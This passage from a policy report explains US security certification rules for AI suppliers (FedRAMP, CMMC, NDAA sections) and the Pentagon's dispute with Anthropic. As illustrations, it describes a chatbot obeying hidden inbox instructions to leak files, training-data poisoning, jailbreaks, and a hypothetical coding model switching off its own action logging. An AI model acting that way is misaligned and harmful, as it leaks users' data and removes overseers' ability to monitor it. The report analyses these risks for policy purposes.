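Updates were slow too. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that requests to make significant changes to an authorised service took four to 12 months. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, so agencies would have been using old ones.

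FedRAMP then completed 144 authorisations in a single fiscal year, cleared the backlog and cut the final review to under 30 days. It did this partly by moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog and partly by making the review less ambitious. Staff stopped trying to eliminate all risk and instead checked that agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk. The 30 days cover only the last step, so they are not comparable with the two to three years that a newcomer once faced from start to finish.

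The larger reform, FedRAMP 20x, began in March 2025. Providers now show that they achieve a set of security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, instead of writing a long description of each control. They use software to check many of these outcomes continuously. They don't need a sponsor, and they can make a significant change by notifying agencies, without waiting for approval.

In 2026 FedRAMP also renamed its authorisations "certifications", to avoid confusion with an agency's own authorisation to operate, and replaced its three impact levels with four classes, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. FedRAMP's rules (2026) call for more automation in higher classes.

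| Class | Nearest old level | Automated checks per security indicator under 20x | New assessment by a FedRAMP-recognised firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry level) | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | At least 1, recommended | Required |
| C | Moderate | At least 2, required | Required |
| D | High | At least 4, required | Required |

According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), classes B and C opened to all providers on 31 August 2026, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. Class D is still at the pilot stage. Existing Rev5 authorisations should end by the close of 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

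Nobody has good figures on whether 20x is cheaper. In a 2024 audit, the Government Accountability Office collected estimates of what authorisation cost agencies and providers. The estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because people counted different things. The 2022 Act requires providers to report what they pay for independent assessments, but FedRAMP did not propose rules for this until January 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). Dropping the sponsor and the long written descriptions should save money, but automated checks cost money to build, so a small company with little automation might not save money overall.

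### The priority track for AI

In August 2025 FedRAMP began moving some AI services to the front of the queue. The track is for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely, and FedRAMP (2025) lists five criteria:

- The service has the features that large organisations expect, such as single sign-on and different permissions for different staff.
- The provider keeps customer data separate, and nothing that a model learns from training on it leaves the customer's environment without permission.
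- At least five large agencies want the service, or the government's council of chief information officers recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's main purchasing catalogue.
- The provider can meet the 20x requirements within two months.

The second criterion is the only one specific to AI, and it covers confidentiality. A developer could meet all five criteria without showing anyone how often its model is wrong or which requests it refuses.

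ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list and was scheduled to reach the low level by early November 2025. A long government shutdown that autumn interrupted FedRAMP's work, and at the end of December GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) still described the first three AI authorisations as on their way to completion. Even with the delay, the process is much faster than two to three years.

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that several developers had obtained certification by 3 November 2026. Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, had the first full Class C certification under the new rules. OpenAI's ChatGPT held a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government held a Class B one. Anthropic had started the process but had not finished it. Agencies can also use a model through a hosting company's authorised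 cloud, so developers' own certifications don't cover every model the government can use.

### The Pentagon's own levels

In December 2014 the Pentagon's chief information officer made FedRAMP the minimum security baseline for all the department's cloud services, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)*. The Pentagon then added its own requirements in the Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide. Any provider that hosts Pentagon information must comply with the guide, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's computing, checks each provider and grants a provisional authorisation. The military organisation that wants the service then decides for itself whether to use it.

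The guide sorts information into four impact levels. The numbers skip 1 and 3 because the Pentagon merged those levels into the others. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, hosts each level in the places shown here.

| Level | Information | Where Amazon hosts it |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or non-critical unclassified information | Its ordinary commercial regions in the eastern and western US, or GovCloud |
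| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as some technical drawings | GovCloud, a separate region for government work |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | GovCloud |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | A separate Secret Region |

At IL2 the Pentagon adds almost nothing to FedRAMP. In August 2019 DISA signed a blanket authorisation that let military users put IL2 data on any service with a FedRAMP Moderate authorisation, without waiting for separate written approval (HSToday, *DISA Streamlines Approach to Cloud Authorizations*). An early version of the guide added 35 controls at IL4 to the 325 that FedRAMP Moderate then contained, by a count on the personal blog ericskiff. IL5 starts from FedRAMP High and adds further controls. A later edition counts FedRAMP evidence towards IL4, IL5 and IL6, according to Schellman,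 a firm that assesses cloud providers, so a company doesn't have to prove the same things twice.

IL6 is a much bigger step, because the service must run on a closed network with staff who hold security clearances. A model developer could build such a facility and take it through DISA's process, but it is usually easier to install the model weights in a cloud company's existing Secret region. The cloud company has already secured the buildings, servers and network, so the developer mainly has to show that its own software is secure. Cleared engineers from either company must then install each new version, because the closed network is not connected to the developer's ordinary servers. The levels stop at Secret, and Top Secret systems need approval through a separate process.

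All of these are security requirements in the strict sense, so a developer can move a model from IL2 to IL6 without changing any of its answers.

### Did the requirement spread?

FedRAMP's approach has spread to state and local governments through a similar scheme, GovRAMP (formerly StateRAMP), and Texas has its own version, TX-RAMP. GovRAMP and FedRAMP draw on the same NIST catalogue of controls. Elevate's *GovRAMP vs FedRAMP*, a guide from a compliance consultancy, explains that a company with GovRAMP's "Ready" status also qualifies for the second level of TX-RAMP. A supplier can therefore document a control once and use the evidence in several markets. The spread of FedRAMP's approach resembles how states and universities copied federal accessibility rules.

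The evidence on private customers is much weaker. Schoemaker (2024) argues in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* that companies often carry processes developed for government contracts over to their commercial business. He also calls NIST's cybersecurity framework a de facto standard around the world. But a company can adopt that framework without approval and apply as much of it as it likes. FedRAMP authorisation applies to a particular product, which gives the supplier a reason to limit the burden to one version of it.

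Coalfire, a firm that assesses cloud providers, reports in *Highlights from OMB M-24-15* that most providers build a separate copy of their service for FedRAMP and leave the commercial version unchanged. FedRAMP admits that its requirements effectively forced them to do this, and that the government versions were worse and more expensive. Nearly every service it authorised in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years was aimed at the government.

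The cost model from the first section helps explain this. If a company had to wait up to a year for permission to change its product, applying the rule to everybody would have delayed updates for its commercial customers too. That made R, the cost of applying the rule everywhere, very high. A separate version was expensive, but it let the company keep updating the product that earned most of its money.

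Amazon's ordinary US regions are a counterexample. They meet IL2 through their FedRAMP authorisation, so a private business that rents servers there shares infrastructure that has passed a federal assessment. Changes to infrastructure are less visible than changes to an application, and the same locks and access rules suit almost every customer. It is hard to say how much this improved those customers' security, because a large cloud company would have needed good security anyway to attract banks and hospitals.

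OMB now wants suppliers to stop making separate versions of their products for government. In her memorandum, Young tells FedRAMP not to encourage dedicated government services and predicts that providers will build security improvements into their core products for all customers. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) forbids agencies to add their own security requirements unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. FedRAMP 20x lets companies change their products without prior approval, which lowers R and makes a single version more attractive.

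But civilians may gain nothing new from a single version. FedRAMP now accepts some evidence that companies already produce for private buyers. For Class A, a provider can start from a recent SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial audit of a company's controls over several months. In this case, the government is adopting a standard from the private market. If 20x succeeds by requiring little more than good suppliers already do, it will produce fewer separate versions but also less spillover.

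Private demand for FedRAMP itself seems to come mostly from companies that work for the government, which makes it flow-down rather than spillover. For example, a DFARS clause requires defence contractors that keep certain controlled information in an outside cloud to use one that meets the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or an equivalent.

### What the assessors look at

FedRAMP assesses the security of the service that hosts a model. The indicators that even a Class A provider must address include logging changes, restricting network traffic, managing accounts, training staff and reviewing plans for responding to incidents. None of them concerns whether a chatbot invents sources, helps a user make a weapon or gives different answers to people of different political views. Young's memorandum allows "red team" exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, but these are meant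 to test the cloud service's security.

Security and behaviour are harder to separate in AI than in email. Suppose a chatbot with access to an official's inbox reads a message containing hidden instructions to forward confidential files, and follows them. Every login and firewall might have worked as intended, and the official was entitled to read the files, but the model's response to the message caused a leak. An assessor who checked only the surrounding system could easily miss this weakness, although it leads to the sort of breach that FedRAMP exists to prevent.

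Even as a security scheme, FedRAMP protects only part of what matters about a frontier model. It is meant to protect the government's information, and 20x limits the assessment to parts of the service that can directly affect customers' information. That would normally include the model weights on the servers that answer agencies' requests, but probably not another copy on the developer's research computers, even though a thief who took that copy would have the same model.

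Adding tests of model behaviour to FedRAMP would also weaken its main advantage, which is that agencies can reuse each other's reviews. A control that locks accounts after failed logins works the same way at the Department of Agriculture as at the Treasury, so one department can rely on the other's inspection. A model's low error rate on crop reports is a much less reliable guide to how it will handle tax disputes. Reuse would work better for abilities that a model has wherever it runs, such as hacking, because a central laboratory could measure them once and share the results with every agency.

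## CMMC and the planned security rules for AI suppliers

FedRAMP checks the cloud services that agencies use, while the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks the computers on which Pentagon suppliers hold drawings, test results and other government information. Congress has told the Pentagon to base its security rules for AI suppliers on CMMC. The Pentagon had not yet published those rules in July 2026, when it suspended the outside audits that CMMC was about to make compulsory for many suppliers.

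### Why the Pentagon stopped taking suppliers' word

In November 2010 President Obama signed Executive Order 13556, which created a single category, controlled unclassified information (CUI), for material that is not secret but that a law or policy requires the government to protect. Contractors hold a great deal of CUI, and in 2013 the Pentagon began to require safeguards for some of it through a new DFARS clause, 252.204-7012. In 2015 NIST published Special Publication (SP) 800-171, a list of suitable safeguards, and the Pentagon gave contractors until the end of 2017 to adopt them.

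The clause also requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, but nobody routinely inspected their networks. Companies vouched for their own compliance and that of relevant subcontractors, and PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* describes Pentagon officials considering spot checks on smaller suppliers. Companies had little reason to be strict because safeguards cost money, a rival that skipped them could bid lower, and the Pentagon bore most of the damage when drawings leaked.

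In early 2018 Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor, including plans for a submarine-launched anti-ship missile. The following year the Pentagon's inspector general audited a group of contractors and found that they did not consistently use required safeguards such as multifactor authentication.

The Pentagon started work on CMMC in 2019, and Congress backed it in the NDAA that December. The first version, from January 2020, had five levels, which the Pentagon cut to three in November 2021 after complaints about complexity. It published the rule that set up the programme in October 2024 and the DFARS rule that put it into contracts in September 2025. The first phase began on 10 November 2025, 15 years after Obama's order.

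### Levels and scores

According to the Pentagon's CMMC page, a company must have the right CMMC level to win a contract, so CMMC is a minimum requirement. The level depends on the information the company will handle.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information from a government contract | 15 basic ones | The company, every year | In force |
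| 2 | CUI | 110, from SP 800-171 | The company or, for most contracts, an outside assessor, every three years | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programmes | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years | Suspended |

Most of the 110 requirements are ordinary good practice, such as keeping logs, wiping old drives and escorting visitors. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, so its score can fall far below zero. With at least 88 points it can get a conditional pass and 180 days to close the gaps, but in general it can postpone only one-point requirements. A company that lacks only multifactor authentication therefore fails with 105 points, even though one that misses twenty one-point requirements may pass with 90.

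All 110 are security requirements and have no bearing on what the supplier's product does.

### Flow-down and false scores

Suppose a drone maker sends a CUI drawing of a bracket to a twelve-person machine shop. Because of flow-down, the shop needs Level 2 even if it has never dealt with the Pentagon. If an employee then pastes the drawing into a chatbot, the shop breaches the DFARS clause unless the chatbot's cloud meets the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or an equivalent. The clause therefore already affects AI developers who want defence contractors as customers, even if those developers have no Pentagon contract.

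The main penalty for a false score comes from the False Claims Act. In January 2021 MORSE Corp, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSE did not correct the score it had reported until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, and it later paid $4.6 million to settle the case. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a post by Hive Systems, a security firm that sells CMMC services, cites this case and an $875,000 settlement with Georgia Tech Research Corporation. It points out that a company is liable for a false certification even if no one breaks into its network.

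The lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that suspending outside audits could increase this legal risk, because the government will look harder at what contractors say about themselves. That should make some companies more careful. But the threat depends on somebody exposing a false score, and MORSE's 246-point error lasted for over two years.

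*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that self-assessed scores reached a record high in 2026 while contractors doubted their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar gap in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell compliance products to contractors and benefit from poor results, though MORSE's score was also too high.

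### The suspension of July 2026

Phase II would have introduced outside assessments for Level 2 on 10 November 2026. Phase III would have added Level 3 a year later, and by November 2028 CMMC would have applied to all covered contracts. The Pentagon's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), a notice of 13 July, suspended this rollout, citing "prohibitive compliance costs" that drive innovative companies away. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) reports that contracting officers had to remove the requirements for outside assessments and Level 3 from existing contracts and new solicitations. Self-assessments continue, the government still inspects some companies itself, and the DFARS clause still binds everyone it bound before.

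A shortage of assessors was an obstacle. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 92 approved assessment organisations in late 2025. The Pentagon's 2024 rule estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment. Since certificates last three years, that means about 25,500 assessments a year, or more than five a week for each organisation. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the Pentagon needed thousands of assessment organisations or individual assessors, when it had around 100.

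The argument about cost is less convincing. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. But the Pentagon has required the safeguards since 2017, and only the outside audit was new. The Pentagon's request for comments drew over 1,100 responses. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes internal summaries of 997 of them, which the trade news outlet Federal News Network obtained. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information counts as CUI, and some also cited the price of the audit. To the extent that the money goes on safeguards, suspending the audit saves a company little unless it was not going to install them.

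Contractors can also recover some of the cost. Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) quotes a CMMC official who expected contractors to pass the cost on to the government through their rates. This helps a large company with steady contracts more than a small one that must pay for the audit before it has won a contract.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has a different objection, which matters more for AI. An assessment records a company's security on one day, and Davies wants checks that keep up with attackers. Davies said that "Compliance doesn't equal security" and complained that CMMC ignores the machines on factory floors (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). According to Davies, more than half of the respondents supported the pause.

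The programme's defenders include people with a stake in it. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment organisations, told the Pentagon that nothing can replace third-party checks. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who led the creation of CMMC and later served as the Pentagon's chief information officer, opposes loosening the standard. The history of the DFARS clause before 2019 supports their case for some outside check, but it gives no reason to prefer a certificate every three years over frequent spot checks.

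A task force was due to report in mid-September. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes short- and medium-term steps the task force outlined. According to Hive Systems, the task force's options include clearer marking of controlled unclassified information (CUI), credit for work done under other security schemes, and a narrower restart of Phase II. These were still proposals at the end of October.

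### Section 1513: protecting the model itself

CMMC protects information that the government owns or needs protected. A developer that used its own money to train a model for general sale can reasonably argue that the model weights are not CUI. Congress addressed this gap in Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA, which became law on 18 December 2025.

Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to develop a cybersecurity and physical security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework covers weights, source code, training data, the methods used to develop a system and the software used to evaluate whether it is trustworthy. It applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under a contract "or other agreement" with the Pentagon. That wording matters because the 2025 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI were "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form of contract that the FAR and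 DFARS mostly do not govern.

The framework must deal with theft, accidental exposure, counterfeit parts, tampering and data poisoning. In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants material in the training data to change the model's behaviour. An enemy might add thousands of web pages that teach a model to describe a certain missile launcher as a farm vehicle. Poisoning differs from the theft of drawings, the problem CMMC addresses, because an attacker can damage the product without entering the supplier's network.

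The list also includes insider threats, but it mentions only those involving the Pentagon's own workforce. If a developer's engineer copied the weights onto a drive, that would fall under the general theft provisions, which leave the details to the Pentagon.

The requirements must be stricter where theft or tampering would cause more harm. The strictest tier, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks. As far as feasible, the Pentagon must draw on NIST's SP 800 series and design the framework as an extension of existing schemes such as CMMC. It must then amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to require suppliers to follow the framework.

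The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI development and deployment. Congress did not specify how much weight to give each. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI expect the Pentagon to favour speed. They cite a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who accepts that view could weigh both sides as the law requires and still impose very few security requirements.

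### Section 1512 and the missed or silent deadlines

Section 1512 of the same law covers the Pentagon's own practice, giving it 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI, including standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The policy must address attacks specific to AI. Some resemble ordinary hacking, such as hiding malicious code in a model's file so that it runs when somebody loads the model. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to build a copy.

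Two of the listed attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injection, work through the model's behaviour. A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions planted in the material it reads, as when a chatbot obeys hidden instructions in an official's inbox. A security policy that covers both attacks has to include tests of the model's behaviour, which neither FedRAMP nor CMMC requires. Section 1512 places this duty on the Pentagon and does not directly bind suppliers.

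The Pentagon had to give congressional committees a status update on Section 1513 by 16 June 2026 and a review of its AI security under Section 1512 by 31 August. Neither document appears to be public, though the Pentagon may have delivered them without publishing them. No framework or draft DFARS rule under Section 1513 seems to have appeared either, but Congress set no deadline for those. The suspension of CMMC makes delay more likely, since officials would be extending a scheme whose future they have not settled.

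Other parts of the government may draft some of the content for the planned security rules first. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. The guidance would not bind suppliers by itself, but the Pentagon could copy it into a contract.

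### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed more specific duties. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

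| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report a national security incident, such as theft of model weights | 72 hours after discovering it |
| Report a material vulnerability or concerning model behaviour | Seven days after discovering that it is material |
| Certify that the information it has given is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

Companies would also describe their security practices and disclose who has access to the weights and to training. They would have to report unauthorised access, sabotage, and cases where a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. The Pentagon would issue voluntary security guidance alongside the rules.

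The 72-hour limit matches the existing DFARS clause. The duty to report a model's behaviour is new, though Gillibrand had proposed a version of it in June in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. That bill defines "materially concerning model behavior" to include deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action, automated research towards more powerful AI, and a marked increase in skill at cyberattacks or in knowledge relevant to chemical or biological weapons. The company has to report such behaviour only if it has not already told the Pentagon.

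Suppose a developer's coding model, during testing, switches off the program that logs its actions. Under FedRAMP and CMMC, the developer could keep this to itself as long as no government information leaked. Under the October bill, it would probably have to tell the Pentagon within a week of deciding that the event was material. This would still not be a behavioural requirement, because the developer could report the event and sell the model unchanged, leaving the Pentagon to decide how to respond.

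The seven days start only once the company has decided that the problem is material, so a company that takes two months to decide can delay its report by two months. A duty to report also gives developers a reason to test less, since they don't have to report problems they haven't found. The Pentagon could reduce both problems by requiring a minimum amount of testing and defining "material" with examples. The rule also needs to specify whether the $100 million threshold refers to a contract's ceiling or to actual spending, because the government may spend much less than the ceiling.

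Similar but weaker proposals have circulated in the House. An amendment that Congressman Ronny Jackson offered to the next NDAA in June 2026 would have the Pentagon publish explicitly voluntary guidance on insider threats at AI contractors. In a Fox interview about Chinese insider threats in US AI labs, Banks described language on insider-threat reporting as part of the NDAA. By early December 2026, the Senate bill had not become law, and no committee vote on it had been reported. The NDAA is its most likely route to becoming law, because Congress passes one every year.

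### Could this become the industry's standard?

In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Section 1513 rules to significantly affect AI security in the general market, and thinks they may help establish de facto standards outside defence. The firm bases this on how much the Pentagon buys, but acknowledges that CMMC took years to finalise and that many contractors were still unprepared when it arrived.

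CMMC took almost six years to get from the 2019 law into contracts, and the Pentagon suspended its main part eight months later. At the same pace, AI suppliers would first see a Section 1513 clause in late 2031. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* estimates that rules ordered by an NDAA can take two to four years or longer, which would mean the end of 2027 at the earliest. The content can also go out of date. CMMC still uses the second revision of SP 800-171, which NIST replaced in May 2024, and a list of attacks on AI would become outdated much faster.

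CMMC has had little visible effect on civilian products. A contractor can keep controlled unclassified information on a small separate network, have only that network assessed and run the rest of the business as before. NIST's list of safeguards, SP 800-171, has spread further than CMMC certification, though still only to companies that sell to governments. Canada based its own certification for defence suppliers on a version of the list, and in January 2025 the US government proposed extending the list to contractors of civilian agencies.

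Model weights are harder to isolate than drawings because, if a developer sells the same model to the army and the public, a thief can steal any copy. A rule that no employee may copy the weights on their own would therefore have to cover every copy. Limiting the rule to the military product would require training a separate model, so S, the cost of a separate version, would usually be much higher than R, the cost of applying the rule everywhere, making spillover likely. Civilians would then be safer from criminals or foreign states misusing a stolen model, but the rule wouldn't change how their chatbots behave.

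The Pentagon could prevent this by writing the rule narrowly, such as by covering only copies on servers that handle its requests. Section 1513 allows this, since requirements must be "narrowly tailored" to each supplier's technology. The Pentagon could also make the strictest tier too demanding. If protection like that of classified networks required security clearances for everyone who works with the weights, developers would lose many researchers who are foreign citizens, and some developers would probably give up the Pentagon's business instead.

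CMMC's worst practical problems should be smaller for frontier developers. These developers are few enough that a modest team of government assessors could inspect them all, and a $100,000 audit is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The burden could still fall on small firms that adapt or host models, because Section 1513, unlike the Banks-Gillibrand bill, has no minimum contract size.

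Tillipman's observation that suppliers adjust before a mandate arrives may hold better here than it did for CMMC. The machine shop gained nothing from protecting the Pentagon's drawing, but a frontier developer's weights are among its most valuable property, so it has good commercial reasons to adopt many of these safeguards before a contract clause requires them. The rules would add most by requiring protection against foreign intelligence services, which costs more than a company would choose to spend, and prompt disclosure of incidents that it would rather keep quiet.

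## The "any lawful use" clause and the exclusion of Anthropic

By early 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was authorised at FedRAMP High and at the Pentagon's cloud Impact Levels 4 and 5, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon then excluded Claude because Anthropic would not drop two limits on its military use. The "any lawful use" clause at the centre of this dispute requires suppliers to give up some safeguards, unlike FedRAMP and CMMC, which require them to add more.

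### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), the memorandum in which he judged slow adoption a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

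A usage policy is a developer's list of things that customers may not do with its model. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the military may use the model for anything the law allows, and the developer's policy no longer applies. A developer must accept the clause to win a contract.

Hegseth's second sentence may go further than the clause. A contract can permit a use that the developer has still blocked, either by training the model to refuse such requests or by putting a filter in front of it. Tillipman (2026) thinks, in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, that the wording can reasonably cover these technical limits as well as contractual ones. On that reading, the sentence is a requirement on the model's behaviour, although Hegseth set no test for it.

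The memorandum also required the Pentagon's AI office to get new models to users within 30 days of their public release. Because new versions come out often, the military depends on a model that its supplier keeps retraining, a point that became important in court.

### What the two exceptions covered

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Its usage policy allowed more than the public one, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting a weapon choose and attack people without a human decision.

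Anthropic had little power to enforce those two limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov to do. A monitor scored requests for risk, but it could not block them, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an official had used the model to compile files on a million Americans, Anthropic could have complained of a breach of contract, but only if it found out. When the request was made, only the model's training could have led it to refuse.

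### From negotiation to exclusion

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. Officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

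Michael grew more suspicious after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

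Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

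Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on contract language. The Pentagon's chief information officer soon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

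### The case for each side

The Pentagon's first argument is about accountability. Commanders answer to an elected president and to laws that Congress passed, while a software supplier answers to its owners. A supplier's limits can also hinder a commander during an attack. Suppose two hundred drones attack a base, too many for the crew to approve each shot. Shooting them down may not count as lethal autonomous warfare if none of the aircraft has a pilot, but it might if some do. A commander should not have to work out how a supplier's definitions apply during the attack. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company to get an exception.

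Its second argument is about control, because Anthropic decides how to train each new version and nobody can yet read a model's weights and rule out a hidden tendency to refuse. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

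Anthropic defends its two exceptions on different grounds. It considers Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people, and says it knows the model's failures from training and testing it. It also argues that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an official may lawfully read one stranger's public posts, but a model could read everybody's and assemble a file on each person.

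Anthropic also says it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this in California. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before approving it. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a customer who distrusts a model can stop buying it.

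Testing could narrow the disagreement about weapons. The Pentagon could measure Claude's errors on a defined task, and Anthropic could lift its limit for that task if the results were good enough. Testing cannot settle the disagreement about surveillance, because Anthropic objects to what current law allows. The argument that elected governments, rather than companies, should make these decisions is strongest on surveillance. But the government decides for itself what is lawful until a court rules, and a secret programme may take years to reach court.

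### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. According to Tillipman, the parts that the company disclosed start from "any lawful use" and then refer to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on 2 March, after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position and some users boycotted ChatGPT. One amendment bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

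| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare with present models | Whatever existing law and Pentagon policy allow |
| Who interprets the limit first | Anthropic | The government |
| Technical control after deployment | None over Claude Gov | Monitoring and filters, which OpenAI says it runs and can update |

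Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could leave the prohibition with little effect. If analysts ask a model to map a foreign network and it also produces profiles of Americans, the Pentagon could call the profiles incidental. OpenAI would have to dispute that afterward. Her best guess, based on press reports, is that these deals are "other transaction" agreements, which the usual law on contract disputes does not cover. If so, OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated.

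The last row of the table complicates the Pentagon's argument about control. OpenAI accepted weaker contract language than Anthropic wanted, but says it keeps a "safety stack" of filters, monitoring and cleared staff. On paper, this gives it more power to interrupt a mission than Anthropic, which had no means of stopping a deployed model. The disclosed terms do not settle whether the filter or the clause prevails if a filter blocks a lawful use. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped the government would tolerate the safety stack if the models were good. He also expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

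The Pentagon did not have to depend on any one of them. In May 2026 it made agreements with eight companies.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for banning a contractor, but they define the risk differently and send challenges to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
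|---|---|---|
| Year | 2010 | 2018 |
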